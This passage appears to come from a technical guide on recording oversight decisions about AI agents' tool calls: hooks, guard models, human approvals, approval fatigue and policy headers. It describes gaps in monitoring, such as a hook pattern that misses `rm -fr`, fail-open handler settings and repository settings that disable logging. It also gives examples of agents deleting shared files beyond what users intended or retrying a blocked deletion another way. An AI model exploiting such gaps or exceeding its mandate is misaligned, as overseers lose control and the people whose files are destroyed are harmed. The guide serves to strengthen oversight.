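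Handlers can also crash, and the developer chooses what happens next. By default, the error ends the agent's run. With the setting `deny`, the framework blocks the call as if the handler had rejected it, and with `proceed`, it continues as if the handler had approved it. Suppose a permission service is offline because of a network fault when the agent tries to delete the archive. The fault prevents the deletion under `deny`, while `proceed` lets the agent delete the archive without a check. The decision record should show "failed" in both cases, with the harness's action recorded as "stopped it" under `deny` and "passed it on" under `proceed`.

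If several handlers return Guide, Strands Agents combines their feedback into one message for the model. The log needs a separate entry for each handler so that a developer can see which feedback each one gave and adjust any handler that is too cautious.

### Sandboxes and network proxies

A sandbox or a network proxy, which checks outgoing connections, usually acts after the harness has approved the call. Codex also uses the sandbox's limits to decide which calls to review. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, an independent article by Vaughan (12 May 2026), Codex runs actions that the sandbox permits without sending them to a reviewer, but editing files outside the permitted folders triggers a review. If an administrator had added `/srv/shared` to the writable folders, that entry could have let the archive's deletion run without review. A record of an unreviewed action should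 include the entry that allowed it.

A sandbox's block, like AgentBouncer's, can reach the harness as an ordinary error, such as `ShellError` in Claude Code's `tool_result` event. The event's detailed parameters include `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, which helps show whether the command was meant to run outside the sandbox. The sandbox's own entry should include the denied operation, the path and the boundary that applied.

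Network proxies can provide more detail. In a comment dated 18 February on a proposed change to Codex, mcgrew-oai (2026) describes an event for every network policy decision. Its main fields are the scope, decision, source and reason. The source is either `baseline_policy` or `decider`, which appears to be a component that can overrule the baseline. An event with the decision `allow` and the reason `not_allowed` marks such an override. A log of the decision alone would not show that the baseline policy had not permitted the connection.

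Suppose the disk-space agent tries to upload the archive to a cloud service before deleting it. The harness approves the upload command, but the proxy blocks the connection. If the agent then deletes the archive anyway, the blocked connection is the most important entry in the log because it means no backup exists. The proxy's entry should include the ID of the tool call that opened the connection, since a single script can try dozens of addresses.

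### Guard models

A rule returns the same result for the same command, so its text and version explain the decision. A guard model's result depends on the context it received and may vary between runs. OpenAI describes the reviewer in Codex as a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely impact. To explain a guard model's decision, a reader needs the model's exact version, the policy text, and the model's full input and output.

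In Codex, a user can write policy instructions for the reviewer, but a policy the company manages centrally takes precedence. A log that stored only the user's file could show a permissive policy next to a denial that came from the company's stricter one.

A guard model's verdict is also an opinion, and the record shouldn't present it as a fact about the action. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guard models on 324 computer actions that people had labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the human label 79.9% of the time. When it labelled an action unsafe, it was right 84% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reason code such as `GUARD_JUDGED_UNSAFE` is still more accurate than `UNSAFE`. OSGuard's distinction between "unrelated" and "unsafe" is also worth keeping, because an agent that strayed from its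 task needs a different correction from one that was about to destroy files.

Users can sometimes override a guard model's denial. According to OpenAI's undated guide *Auto-review*, an override in Codex covers only one retry of the exact action that was denied. The retry goes back to the guard model along with the override, and the guard model can deny it again. If the archive is then deleted, the guard model's second verdict allowed the deletion, and the user's override made that verdict possible. The record should list the guard model as the final decider and the user as a contributor who authorised the action.

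### When code rewrites the call

Suppose a custom approver in Inspect narrows the deletion to the archive's temporary folder. For tools that Inspect runs itself, UK AISI's page on tool approval, as of 24 November 2026, describes three records that together preserve the change:

```
MODEL OUTPUT                (what the model proposed)
  rm -rf /srv/shared/archive

APPROVAL EVENT              (what the approver received and returned)
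  call:      rm -rf /srv/shared/archive
  decision:  modify
  modified:  rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/tmp

TOOL EVENT                  (what ran)
  rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/tmp
```

The approval event is the essential one. The other two would show that the command changed but not where in the process that happened.

In Inspect, an approver may change a tool call's arguments, but if it substitutes a different tool, Inspect stops the test case with an error. An altered call is therefore still recognisable as a version of the model's proposal, which it wouldn't be if an approver could replace a deletion with an email. Inspect's built-in human approver can't modify calls because it gives the operator no way to enter a new one, so a "modify" entry points to a custom approver, which could be code, a model or a person using a custom interface.

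Claude Code has no separate value for alterations. A permission decision can replace the arguments through a field called `updatedInput`, and Anthropic warns that the parameters in `tool_decision` may then differ from those in `tool_result`. A reader has to compare the two events:

```
tool_decision                                  tool_result
  tool_use_id:  toolu_0412                       tool_use_id:      toolu_0412
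  decision:     accept                           decision_type:    accept
  source:       hook                             decision_source:  hook
  full_command: rm -rf /srv/shared/archive       full_command:     rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/tmp
```

On its own, the left event suggests that a hook approved deleting the whole archive. The right event shows a harmless clean-up, with no sign that the model had asked for anything else. Each event includes the command only if detail logging is on, so by default neither shows any trace of the change.

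A program that makes this comparison automatically should ignore details that `tool_result` can contain but that don't exist before the command runs, such as the identifier of a new version in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. The event's general copy of the arguments cuts off any value longer than 512 characters, so the comparison may miss a change near the end of a long script. A difference also doesn't show which hook made the change, so the hook that rewrites a command should log both versions itself.

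In Strands Agents, a Transform changes the arguments in place, and later handlers see only the new version. A guard model that runs after the change would evaluate the deletion of a temporary folder and might reasonably approve it. The early proposal entry is therefore essential, because without it the original command may be recorded only in the model's output.

Keeping both versions can also expose a faulty rewrite. If a programming error put a space in the hook's new path, the command would become `rm -rf /srv/shared/archive /tmp`, which deletes the entire archive and the server's temporary folder. If the log contained only the final command, an investigator would blame the model for a wider deletion than it proposed.

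The harness also needs to report the change to the model. If the tool result reports only success, the agent will probably tell the operator that it has deleted the archive and freed all of its space. The harness can prevent this by adding a note to the result, such as "A rule narrowed this command to `/srv/shared/archive/tmp`. The rest of the archive is still there."

### When feedback leads to a safer proposal

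A guard model can change the outcome without editing the command. In OSGuard, the guard model reviews each proposed action before it runs. If the guard model blocks the action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action from the same state. The agent gets at most two retries. If the guard model also blocks the third proposal, the run ends as a failure and the system records the final block.

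Suppose the guard model blocks the deletion of the archive and replies that the folder holds other departments' files. The agent then proposes deleting only the temporary folder, and the guard model approves. The block prompted this safe result, so the record should not credit the agent's model alone. Nor should it say that the guard model altered the action, because the guard model never wrote a command and the agent's model could have responded with something worse.

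As with any retry, the second command gets its own proposal entry with a link to the first. That entry names the model as the author and records what prompted it:

```
PROPOSAL p-0412
author:        model
arguments:     rm -rf /srv/shared/archive

DECISION p-0412
decider_type:  guard model
decision:      rejected
reason_code:   GUARD_JUDGED_UNSAFE
feedback:      "This folder holds other departments' files."

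PROPOSAL p-0413
author:        model
retry_of:      p-0412
prompted_by:   guard-model feedback on p-0412
arguments:     rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/tmp

DECISION p-0413
decider_type:  guard model
decision:      approved
```

A summary or dashboard with room for only one label could use "revised after block". This label doesn't mean that the second command was safer, which is a separate judgement.

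The exact feedback is worth recording because it shows how much the model contributed. In the example, the guard model described a problem and the model had to find a solution. If the feedback had been "Run `rm -rf /srv/shared/archive/tmp` instead", the model would only have copied a command. The guard model would then have decided the change, so the case would effectively be an alteration. If the log stored only "rejected, then approved", a reader couldn't tell these two cases apart.

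Recording the feedback doesn't establish that it caused the improvement, since the model might have reconsidered anyway. Repeating the run without the guard model gives some evidence. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did this with 45 tasks in which an obvious shortcut would damage something, such as unrelated entries in a browsing history. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 62.2% of the tasks safely both with and without the guard model. Adding the guard model reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, and in the remaining 4.4% of guarded runs the agent used up its retries.

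These percentages correspond to very few tasks. The guard model turned one unsafe run into a safe one and ended another unsafe run after the retries, but it also ended one run that had succeeded without it. A company that counted every "revised after block" entry as a prevented accident would probably overestimate how many accidents its guard model prevented. The test used one agent and one guard model, so it is weak evidence of how often feedback helps in other systems.

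The log should also include the rejected proposals in the middle of a series, because they show whether the agent responded to the objection or tried the same deletion another way, such as with a Python script. Vaughan describes a circuit breaker in Codex that can end this cycle of denials and new attempts. Strands Agents sets no limit on retries that Guide triggers after a model response, so the developer's handler has to count them and eventually switch to Deny. When a limit ends the run, the log should give the limit as the reason and the guard model as the decider for each block.

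### Matching the message to the record

An inaccurate denial message can mislead the agent and anyone reading the transcript, so the safest design generates the message and the record from the same fields. If a hook blocks the deletion of the archive, the record might contain `decider_type: code` and `reason_code: SHARED_PATH`, and the harness would turn these into "An automatic rule blocked this command because the folder is shared. No person has reviewed it."

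Anthropic's example hook does this reasonably well. It returns the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook", which Claude Code shows to the model, so the transcript shows that a hook blocked the command. But `tool_decision` has no documented field for the reason, so the company would have to log it from the hook itself to check later whether the message matched the decision.

The message should also state whether the model may retry. After a denial in auto mode, a `PermissionDenied` hook can send the model a message that it may retry the call, but Claude Code ignores this permission if the guard model never produced a verdict. If the model retries, a reader needs to know whether the harness had allowed it to, because the model could be acting on that permission or persisting despite the denial.

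It may be better to give the model less detail than the log contains. Anthropic's example script checks for the exact text `rm -rf`, so it misses `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. A message that quoted the pattern would make this gap easy to find. The harness can instead give the model a general reason, such as "This folder is protected", and keep the pattern in the record. It should also record the exact message, because an investigator needs to see what the agent was told to understand why it tried again.

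## Recording what a human reviewer decided

When rules, hooks and guard models leave a tool call undecided, the harness can ask a person. A reader can rely on an entry that reads "person, approved" only if the log also shows whom the harness asked, what it showed them, which answer they chose and when, and whether they had the authority to make that decision. AWS's undated guide *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation, but it does not list the reviewer's authority.

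### Who answered, and with what authority

Claude Code attaches a `user.id` to every event. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, as of 21 September 2026, this is normally a random identifier that Claude Code generates on its first run. If someone deletes the file that holds it, Claude Code generates a new, unrelated one on the next run. Events also include the user's email address when available, which is better evidence of who the reviewer was, although it identifies the account and not the person at the keyboard.

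Shared accounts make the record of who decided even less reliable. In Claude Tag, where people tag Claude from a shared channel, the agent works under the organisation's identity. Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to identify who tagged it.

In one pattern that AWS describes, a workflow pauses while a reviewer answers in a separate approval app, which passes the answer on using its own credentials. The workflow's history might then name only the app, so AWS recommends keeping the app's own log of who answered and why.

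In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose attaching a record of authority to each workflow. It names the organisation, the user, their role, the data and tools they may use, and when this permission expires. Components may receive a narrower version but never a broader one, and they must refuse to act without the record. Fatouros and colleagues designed it for financial security teams, where one analyst can trigger actions that bind the whole institution, and they don't claim to have validated it in production.

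The file-server company could copy the operator's role and the expiry time into each decision entry. If the operator may delete cache files but not other departments' documents, an approval to delete the archive would be genuine but unauthorised, and the harness should have refused to act on it. The entry should record the role the operator held that night, because the operator may have changed jobs by the time anyone investigates.

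### How a prompt can end

Claude Code has four values for a user's decision. As of 10 October 2026, Anthropic's guide assigns them as follows, and the last column lists what a decision record should add:

| What happened | Claude Code's value | Addition to the record |
|---|---|---|
| The person allowed one call | `user_temporary` | Scope: this call |
| The person allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session | `user_temporary` | Scope: this session |
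| The person chose "Yes, and don't ask again for …" | `user_permanent` | The text and identifier of the saved rule |
| The person chose "No" | `user_reject` | Any reason the person gave |
| The person dismissed the prompt without answering | `user_abort` | "Dismissed" |
| An interruption ended the turn while an Agent SDK or non-interactive session was waiting | `user_abort` | "Interrupted", with the source of the interruption |
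| Nobody answered in time | None listed | "Timed out", with the time limit and the default action |

The name `user_temporary` covers both permission for one edit, which the person has looked at, and permission for edits throughout the session, including changes the model hasn't yet proposed.

Claude Code treats `user_abort` as a rejection. If an operator closes the prompt to look at the folder first, the `decision` field records that they rejected the deletion, and only the `source` field shows that they gave no answer.

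Systems differ in what they do after a timeout. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back to a safe action, usually blocking the operation. Some software has instead continued when a question went unanswered. According to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, dialogs in which the agent asks the user a question no longer continue automatically by default, but users can still turn on an idle timeout. In an older log, or one from a user who turned the timeout on, the agent may have asked whether anyone needed the archive and continued without a reply.

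An undated change list from Anthropic describes a setting, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that makes the harness deny any call that would have waited on a prompt to a person, and lets the agent continue. In that case code makes the decision, even though the rules called for a person to make it.

The reason for asking the reviewer is also worth recording. According to Anthropic's undated engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode returns to manual approval after the guard model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is available to ask, as in non-interactive runs, Claude Code ends the process. An operator who doesn't know about the blocks may think the next approval prompt is routine.

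### One choice and ten calls

Suppose the disk-space agent wants to compress old log files with `gzip`. At the first prompt, the operator chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves a rule that allows every `gzip` command. Nine more calls match the rule. Claude Code logs them differently depending on how the session runs:

| Call | File to compress | Did a person answer? | Source in an interactive session | Source in an Agent SDK or non-interactive session |
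|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `app-01.log` | Yes | `user_permanent` | `user_permanent` |
| 2 | `app-02.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 3 | `app-03.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 4 | `app-04.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 5 | `mail-01.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 6 | `mail-02.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 7 | `web-01.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
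| 8 | `web-02.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 9 | `web-03.log` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| 10 | `archive/contracts.db` | No | `config` | `user_permanent` |

The operator made one choice. A dashboard that counts user decisions would show one approval for the interactive session (10% of calls reviewed by a human) and ten for the other (100%). The 100% figure is wrong, and the error matters for call 10, which compresses a database in the shared archive. The log records that the operator approved that change, but the operator had only seen a request to compress an application log.

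Session-long permissions for file edits have the same problem, with `user_temporary` in place of `user_permanent`. The count can be inflated even in a desktop product with a person present. According to Anthropic's monitoring page for Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, as of 24 November 2026, Cowork tasks follow the rules for Agent SDK sessions.

A reader has to know which kind of session wrote the event to correct the count. The `app.entrypoint` attribute shows how a session was launched, with values such as `cli` and `sdk-ts`. As of 21 September, Anthropic leaves it off by default, so a company that wants it has to set `OTEL_METRICS_INCLUDE_ENTRYPOINT=true` beforehand.

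A hook can supply more direct evidence. Anthropic's hooks reference lists a `PermissionRequest` event that fires when a tool call needs a permission decision. If a hook on that event logs each call's identifier, the log should have an entry for call 1 and none for the other nine. The undated documentation for Cline, another coding agent, lists an `auto_approved` attribute for tool calls, which a reader can check for the same distinction.

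### Standing approvals as separate records

A log can avoid the ambiguity by treating the standing approval as a record of its own. The record gives the person, the time, the exact rule and its expiry date, and each later call refers to it:

```
GRANT
grant_id:       g-031
granted_by:     account op-17
granted_at:     2026-10-19 21:02:11
prompted_by:    gzip app-01.log
rule:           Bash(gzip *)
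expires:        2026-11-19
revoked:        no

DECISION        (call 10)
decider_type:   code
decision:       approved
grant_used:     g-031
arguments:      gzip archive/contracts.db
```

Code decided call 10 by applying a permission that a person had given for something else. With that recorded, an investigator can ask whether the rule was too broad, which is more useful than asking why op-17 approved compressing a database.

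AWS points out that with such grants, a human exercises judgment when giving the grant rather than when the agent acts. It advises limiting each grant to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, and advises against grants that cover every operation of a given type. It also recommends asking for confirmation again at intervals when the risk is higher, and making sure grants can be audited and revoked.

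Many users grant far more than that. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files too. It is unclear from the article whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule.

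Auto mode sets these very broad rules aside and restores them when the user switches to another mode, so a saved rule can be in the settings file without having approved anything that night. The decision entry should refer to a grant only if the harness used it.

An earlier approval can also mislead the guard model. Anthropic tested its guard model on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the model let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said or approved. A person reading the log can make the same mistake, such as by treating a request to "free disk space" as consent to delete the archive.

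### Rejections that nobody made

Claude Code versions before 2.1.216 logged failed permission requests as `user_reject`, so older logs contain human rejections that never happened. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.216* (2026) dates the corrected version to 20 July. That version logs these failures as `config`, which no longer attributes them to a person but doesn't show that the request failed.

The same version also changed what is logged when somebody interrupts the turn while an Agent SDK or non-interactive session is waiting for an answer. Claude Code used to log `user_reject` and now logs `user_abort`.

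Together, these changes can create a false trend. Suppose an application sends 200 permission requests a month. Reviewers answer "No" to ten of them, six requests fail and four end in an interruption:

| | `user_reject` | `user_abort` | `config` | Apparent rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.1.216 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| From 2.1.216 on | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5% |

A manager might conclude that the reviewers had become half as strict, although they behaved as before. The reader needs the `app.version` attribute to separate old events from new ones, and Anthropic also leaves that attribute off by default as of September. Without it, a company can only estimate the date of each upgrade.

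Many old `user_reject` events were real rejections, so they shouldn't all be relabelled as unknown. An investigator can check the application's error log for a callback that failed at the same moment. For new events, the callback should catch its errors and write "failed" with the call's identifier before it returns anything to Claude Code. Claude Code also reports `config` when the connection closes while the request is waiting. The callback can't record that failure, so the application needs a separate check for requests that never received an answer.

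### What the reviewer saw

An approval applies to what the reviewer could read. TechTarget, a technology news site, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that an approval happened, from a decision trail, which also shows what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, edited or rejected. Its main example is hiring, where a recruiter may decide from a software-generated summary of an interview without reading the candidate's answers. Similarly, an operator who approves "Clean up unused files" may be relying on that description without seeing the details of the action.

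When the model in Claude Code writes a shell call, it can include a `description` argument along with the command. Anthropic removes these descriptions and the agent's other prose before its guard model reviews a call, because the agent might otherwise persuade the guard model to make a bad decision. A human reviewer who reads only the description is relying on text that the guard model never receives.

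The record should therefore contain the displayed text. Regenerating it from the arguments is unreliable because a later version of the interface may shorten or arrange them differently. The displayed text can also differ greatly from the action. In an experiment by Anthropic, described below, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command, but approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. A log containing only the executed commands would omit the dangerous command that the prompt displayed.

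Reviewers also need background that doesn't fit in a prompt. AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the relevant data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and arranging them so the main points stand out. A reviewer who works by email can be sent a short-lived link to the saved document. The log should then refer to the document rather than the link, which will have expired by the time an auditor tries it, and should record whether the reviewer opened the document.

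### Whether an approval shows judgment

Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in its engineering article and 97% in its article of 7 August 2026. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them closely. By comparison, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of safe commands that the reviewer rejects anyway. The approval rate is then

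(1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c).

If 1% of prompts are dangerous and a reviewer rejects 2% of the safe ones, the reviewer approves 97.0% of all prompts when they catch every dangerous command and 98.0% when they catch none. These rates are too close for a company to judge its reviewers by how often they approve. The comparison with plans has a similar weakness, because users may reject a plan for being unhelpful rather than dangerous.

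A better test shows people a command that they ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers swapped in the text of a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They then had the auto mode guard model judge the same commands:

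| | The tester blocked it | The tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard model blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| The guard model allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two numbers can be calculated from its totals. The testers caught 143 commands (13.6%), the guard model caught 937 (89%), and about one command in ten got past both.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

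Another reason for caution is that Anthropic ran the study in support of its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and an operator whose colleagues' files are at stake might read more carefully. Nor can the study distinguish between fatigue, automation bias (the tendency to accept a proposal because a machine made it) and failure to understand the command. The remedy for fatigue is fewer prompts, while automation bias calls for more visible warnings and misunderstanding calls for clearer wording.

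Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, so the two groups may also have differed in the work being done.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is strong evidence that a click doesn't prove careful review. It is accurate to log an action as "approved" if that means a person could have stopped it and let it continue, but a click isn't enough evidence to log it as "reviewed". A company that wants evidence of judgment could ask reviewers for a short reason before the riskiest actions, such as why the archive is safe to delete, though a tired reviewer may paste the same sentence every time.

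### When the reviewer takes the blame

When a log names a person, readers may be inclined to hold that person responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system's reputation.

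If an operator approves the deletion of an archive at the sixtieth approval prompt of the evening, the log entry will show the operator's account, the word "approved" and the time. It will not show who decided that the agent should ask sixty times, who wrote the interface or why the model proposed the deletion. AWS considers it a design error by the organisation to send every action to a person regardless of risk, or to show reviewers an action without its context.

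A log should record the reviewer's choice, because an operator who read "delete the archive permanently" and clicked "Yes" bears some responsibility. The record is fairer if it also includes the conditions of that choice, such as the displayed text, the reason for asking and the number of earlier prompts. These fields let an investigator distinguish a careless approval from one that almost anybody would have given.

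### Timing the reviewer

If tracing is on, Claude Code records the time between prompt and answer in a span called `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`, whose duration Anthropic defines as the time spent waiting for the permission decision. This duration is an unreliable measure of attention because it includes time the reviewer spends on other things. A nine-minute wait may mean that the reviewer studied the folder carefully, or that nobody noticed the prompt for eight and a half minutes.

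Short response times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can read a long shell command in 300 milliseconds, so an approval that fast almost certainly came from software or from someone who hadn't read the command. A slow approval doesn't show that the reviewer read it. An "attention score" calculated from response times would therefore be a precise number for attention that was never measured, and reviewers who knew about the score could raise it by waiting before they click.

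An investigator could learn more from finer measurements, such as scrolling or eye movements, but collecting them would require watching the reviewer constantly. Ordinary telemetry already allows some monitoring of reviewers. In Cowork sessions that run through an Anthropic account, events always include the user's email address, which Anthropic suggests filtering out in the monitoring system if that is a concern. A manager with the unfiltered data could rank employees by how often they reject an agent's actions.

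Recording is most justified where the harm would be irreversible. The file-server company could keep the displayed text and both times for every deletion in a shared folder, and only the answer for everything else. It could let only investigators see individual records and give managers totals for each type of prompt. AWS recommends reviewing workflow metrics for signs of fatigue and then adjusting which actions need approval. If reviewers approve a certain prompt a thousand times, each in under a second, it is usually better to stop asking or to ask differently.

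### A record of a shortened command

In another version of the disk-space case, the agent proposes one command that deletes two cache folders and the archive. The approval window shows only the first 60 characters. The operator clicks "Yes", and the archive is gone the next morning. The decision entry reads:

```
DECISION
proposal_id:       p-0467
decider_type:      person
decider_id:        account op-17
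role_at_the_time:  cache operator, may delete in /srv/shared/cache
asked_because:     rule ask-before-deletion, version 2
arguments:         rm -rf /srv/shared/cache/thumbnails
                   /srv/shared/cache/previews /srv/shared/archive
displayed_text:    rm -rf /srv/shared/cache/thumbnails
                   /srv/shared/cache/previe...
display_complete:  no, 60 of 82 characters
full_text_opened:  no
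options_shown:     Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No
choice:            Yes
scope:             this call
decision:          approved
harness_action:    ran the call
asked, answered:   22:14:05, 22:14:11
prompts_before:    41 in this session
contributors:      approval window (shortened the command)
```

The lines for `arguments` and `displayed_text` wrap here, but each is a single command. The operator is still the decider, because the command ran as a result of their answer. But the screen showed only cache folders, which the operator's role allowed them to delete, and did not include the word "archive".

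Two repairs follow from this entry. The approval window should list every folder on its own line and disable "Yes" until it has shown them all. The harness should compare each folder with the operator's role before it acts on the answer, which would have blocked this command even after the approval. The operator could have opened the full text, and the three dots were a reason to do so, but this design was likely to produce a six-second review by the 42nd prompt of a session.

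## Showing in the log which oversight policy was in force

The harness asked the operator about the shortened command because a rule called `ask-before-deletion` applied. Without that rule, the agent would have deleted the archive and the log would contain no decision about it. To interpret a missing decision, a reader has to know which checks were running and what they covered.

Suppose a log contains the proposal to delete the archive and an effect entry confirming that it is gone, with nothing in between. Several situations could leave this record:

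| Situation that night | Meaning of the missing block |
|---|---|
| A check covered shell commands but logged only its objections | The check examined the deletion and allowed it |
| The checks covered only the file-editing tool | Nothing examined the deletion |
| The guard model was observing and wrote to a separate log | It may have objected, but the harness ran the command anyway |
| A rule approved the call without leaving an entry | Somebody had decided in advance to allow such calls |
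| Decision logging was off | Unknown |

The last situation can arise without the operator noticing. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide for versions up to 2.1.287, a settings file in a code repository can switch off Claude Code's event export. An administrator can prevent this by setting the option in the company's managed settings.

Public descriptions of agents usually don't make clear what limits apply to the agent's authority. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, product documents and similar sources. They found a clear account of traces or monitoring in 37, but of the limits on the agent's authority in only 17. They also point out that a trace can record tool calls without the policy version that allowed them. The figures rely mainly on one person's coding of the sources. They also cover only what outsiders can see, so they don't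 show how many companies keep such records internally.

### A policy header

A harness can write the policy into the log before the agent's first action. For the disk-space agent, this policy header might be:

```
POLICY HEADER
policy_id:           pol-31
session:             file-server agent, s-94
in_force_from:       2026-10-06 20:00:00
policy_text:         stored copy, file-server-policy version 31
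policy_hash:         SHA-256 of the stored copy
harness, system:     agent-harness 4.2, Linux
model:               model-a, with fallback to model-b
permission_mode:     default
checks:
  deny rule protect-backups    shell, file tools   enforcing
  guard model, build 3         shell               observing
  approval prompt              shell               enforcing
unmatched_calls:     rejected
not_covered:         calls made inside a script
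unlogged_approvals:  folder listings
may_approve:         op-17 (cache), op-03 (all shared folders)
may_change_mode:     op-03
told_to_model:       "Deletions need approval."
```

The hash shows whether two runs used the same text, but an investigator needs the text itself to find out whether it protected the archive. So the company has to keep every version of the text for as long as it keeps the logs.

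Claude Code can supply part of such a header. From version 2.1.274, it writes a `managed_settings_resolved` event with the sources of the company's managed settings at the start of a session and again if those settings change. If the company sets `OTEL_LOG_MANAGED_SETTINGS=1`, the event also includes a hash and a redacted copy of the settings. Claude Code sorts the keys and removes whitespace before hashing, so reformatting the file doesn't change the hash. Anthropic made the hash optional because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

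The redacted copy keeps a rule's tool name but hides its content. A ban on `rm` would appear as `Bash([REDACTED])`, which shows that the company restricts the shell but not that it forbids deletions. The event also leaves out rules from the user's settings and the project's files, either of which could have determined whether the call was allowed.

Two runs with the same policy text can apply different rules. In Inspect, tool names in a policy are case-sensitive on most systems but not on Windows, according to UK AISI's page on tool approval as of 24 November 2026. A plain name also matches longer names that begin with it, so a rule for `bash` covers `bash_session`. The header should therefore list the tools that each pattern matched when the run began, along with the harness version and operating system.

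A newer policy file may not be in force either. Retrying an evaluation in Inspect reuses the policies saved in the old log, even if the task's policy has since changed. An evaluator who fixed a faulty rule and retried the run would test the faulty rule again. Inspect also lets a policy for the whole evaluation override one for a single task, so the header should show which of the two applied.

### Enforcing and observing

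An enforcing check can stop an action, while an observing check only records whether it would have stopped it, which is useful while a company measures how often a new guard model raises false alarms. If an observing guard model flags the deletion and the harness runs it anyway, the entry should use "would reject", because a reader who saw "rejected" would think that the agent had got past a block.

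The header needs this setting for each check, because one run can mix checks that can block an action with checks that can only report it. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook can block the deletion. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool, so it can only report that the archive is gone. Listing both only as "hook on shell commands" would hide this difference.

A policy engine's decision is also separate from its enforcement. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine that other programs query to check whether to allow a request. OPA logs the decision it returns, but the querying program has to enforce it. If the harness runs a command after OPA returns "false", OPA's log still shows a refusal, and only the harness's own record shows that the command ran.

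### An inventory of hooks

At the start of a session, Claude Code writes a `hook_registered` event for each configured hook. Each event records the point at which the hook runs, its kind and the settings source that defines it. An administrator could use these events to find machines that lack the hook protecting shared folders.

The inventory includes the pattern that selects each hook's tools only when detail logging is on, so a default log can't show whether a `PreToolUse` hook applies to shell commands or only to file edits. The documented fields also omit the hook script's version and contents. If somebody edited the script between two sessions so that it no longer caught `rm`, both sessions would produce the same event. A start-up script can make such edits visible by hashing each hook file and adding the hash to the header.

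Configured hooks don't always run. In safe mode, Claude Code still lists the plugins a user has enabled but doesn't load their hooks. The `safe_mode` attribute on the plugin and hook events indicates safe mode. A skill's hooks can take effect mid-session, so the harness should add a log entry when the agent invokes the skill.

### Coverage gaps and silent approvals

Inspect rejects tool calls that no policy covers, which can mislead someone reading the log. If a policy named only `bash`, the agent couldn't read files through a separate tool, and an evaluator might blame the model for failing to inspect the archive first. UK AISI's example avoids this with a final rule that automatically approves calls to all remaining tools.

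Inspect's log omits these automatic approvals for bridged agents, so a folder listing with no approval entry could mean that the automatic approver allowed it or that nobody had turned approval on. The header distinguishes the two cases, and its `unlogged_approvals` field shows which calls should have no approval entry.

An auditor can check the header of an Inspect log against the tool results in it. Inspect does not allow provider-run tools while an approval policy is active, even if the policy names only other tools. If the log contains a result from a provider-run tool, no approval policy was active when the model generated the response containing that result, even if the header lists one.

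A policy can also appear in an agent's code without taking effect. Inspect lets a developer wrap a section of code in a stricter policy, for example to require human approval of every deletion. But for a bridged agent in a sandbox, a policy set inside the agent's code doesn't reach the process that handles the model's responses, so the developer has to attach the policy to the bridge instead. The header should come from the component that applies the policy, because a header generated from the agent's code would list a check that never ran.

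Company-wide policies have similar gaps. Claude Code can fetch managed settings from a server, but Anthropic says that Claude Tag channel sessions and Cowork sessions don't receive them. An auditor who assumed that the company's ban on `rm` applied everywhere would be wrong about both kinds of session.

### A mode change before the deletion

Claude Code writes a `permission_mode_changed` event with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut or leaving plan mode. The trigger is missing if the change came through the Agent SDK, so the application should log which person or code requested the change.

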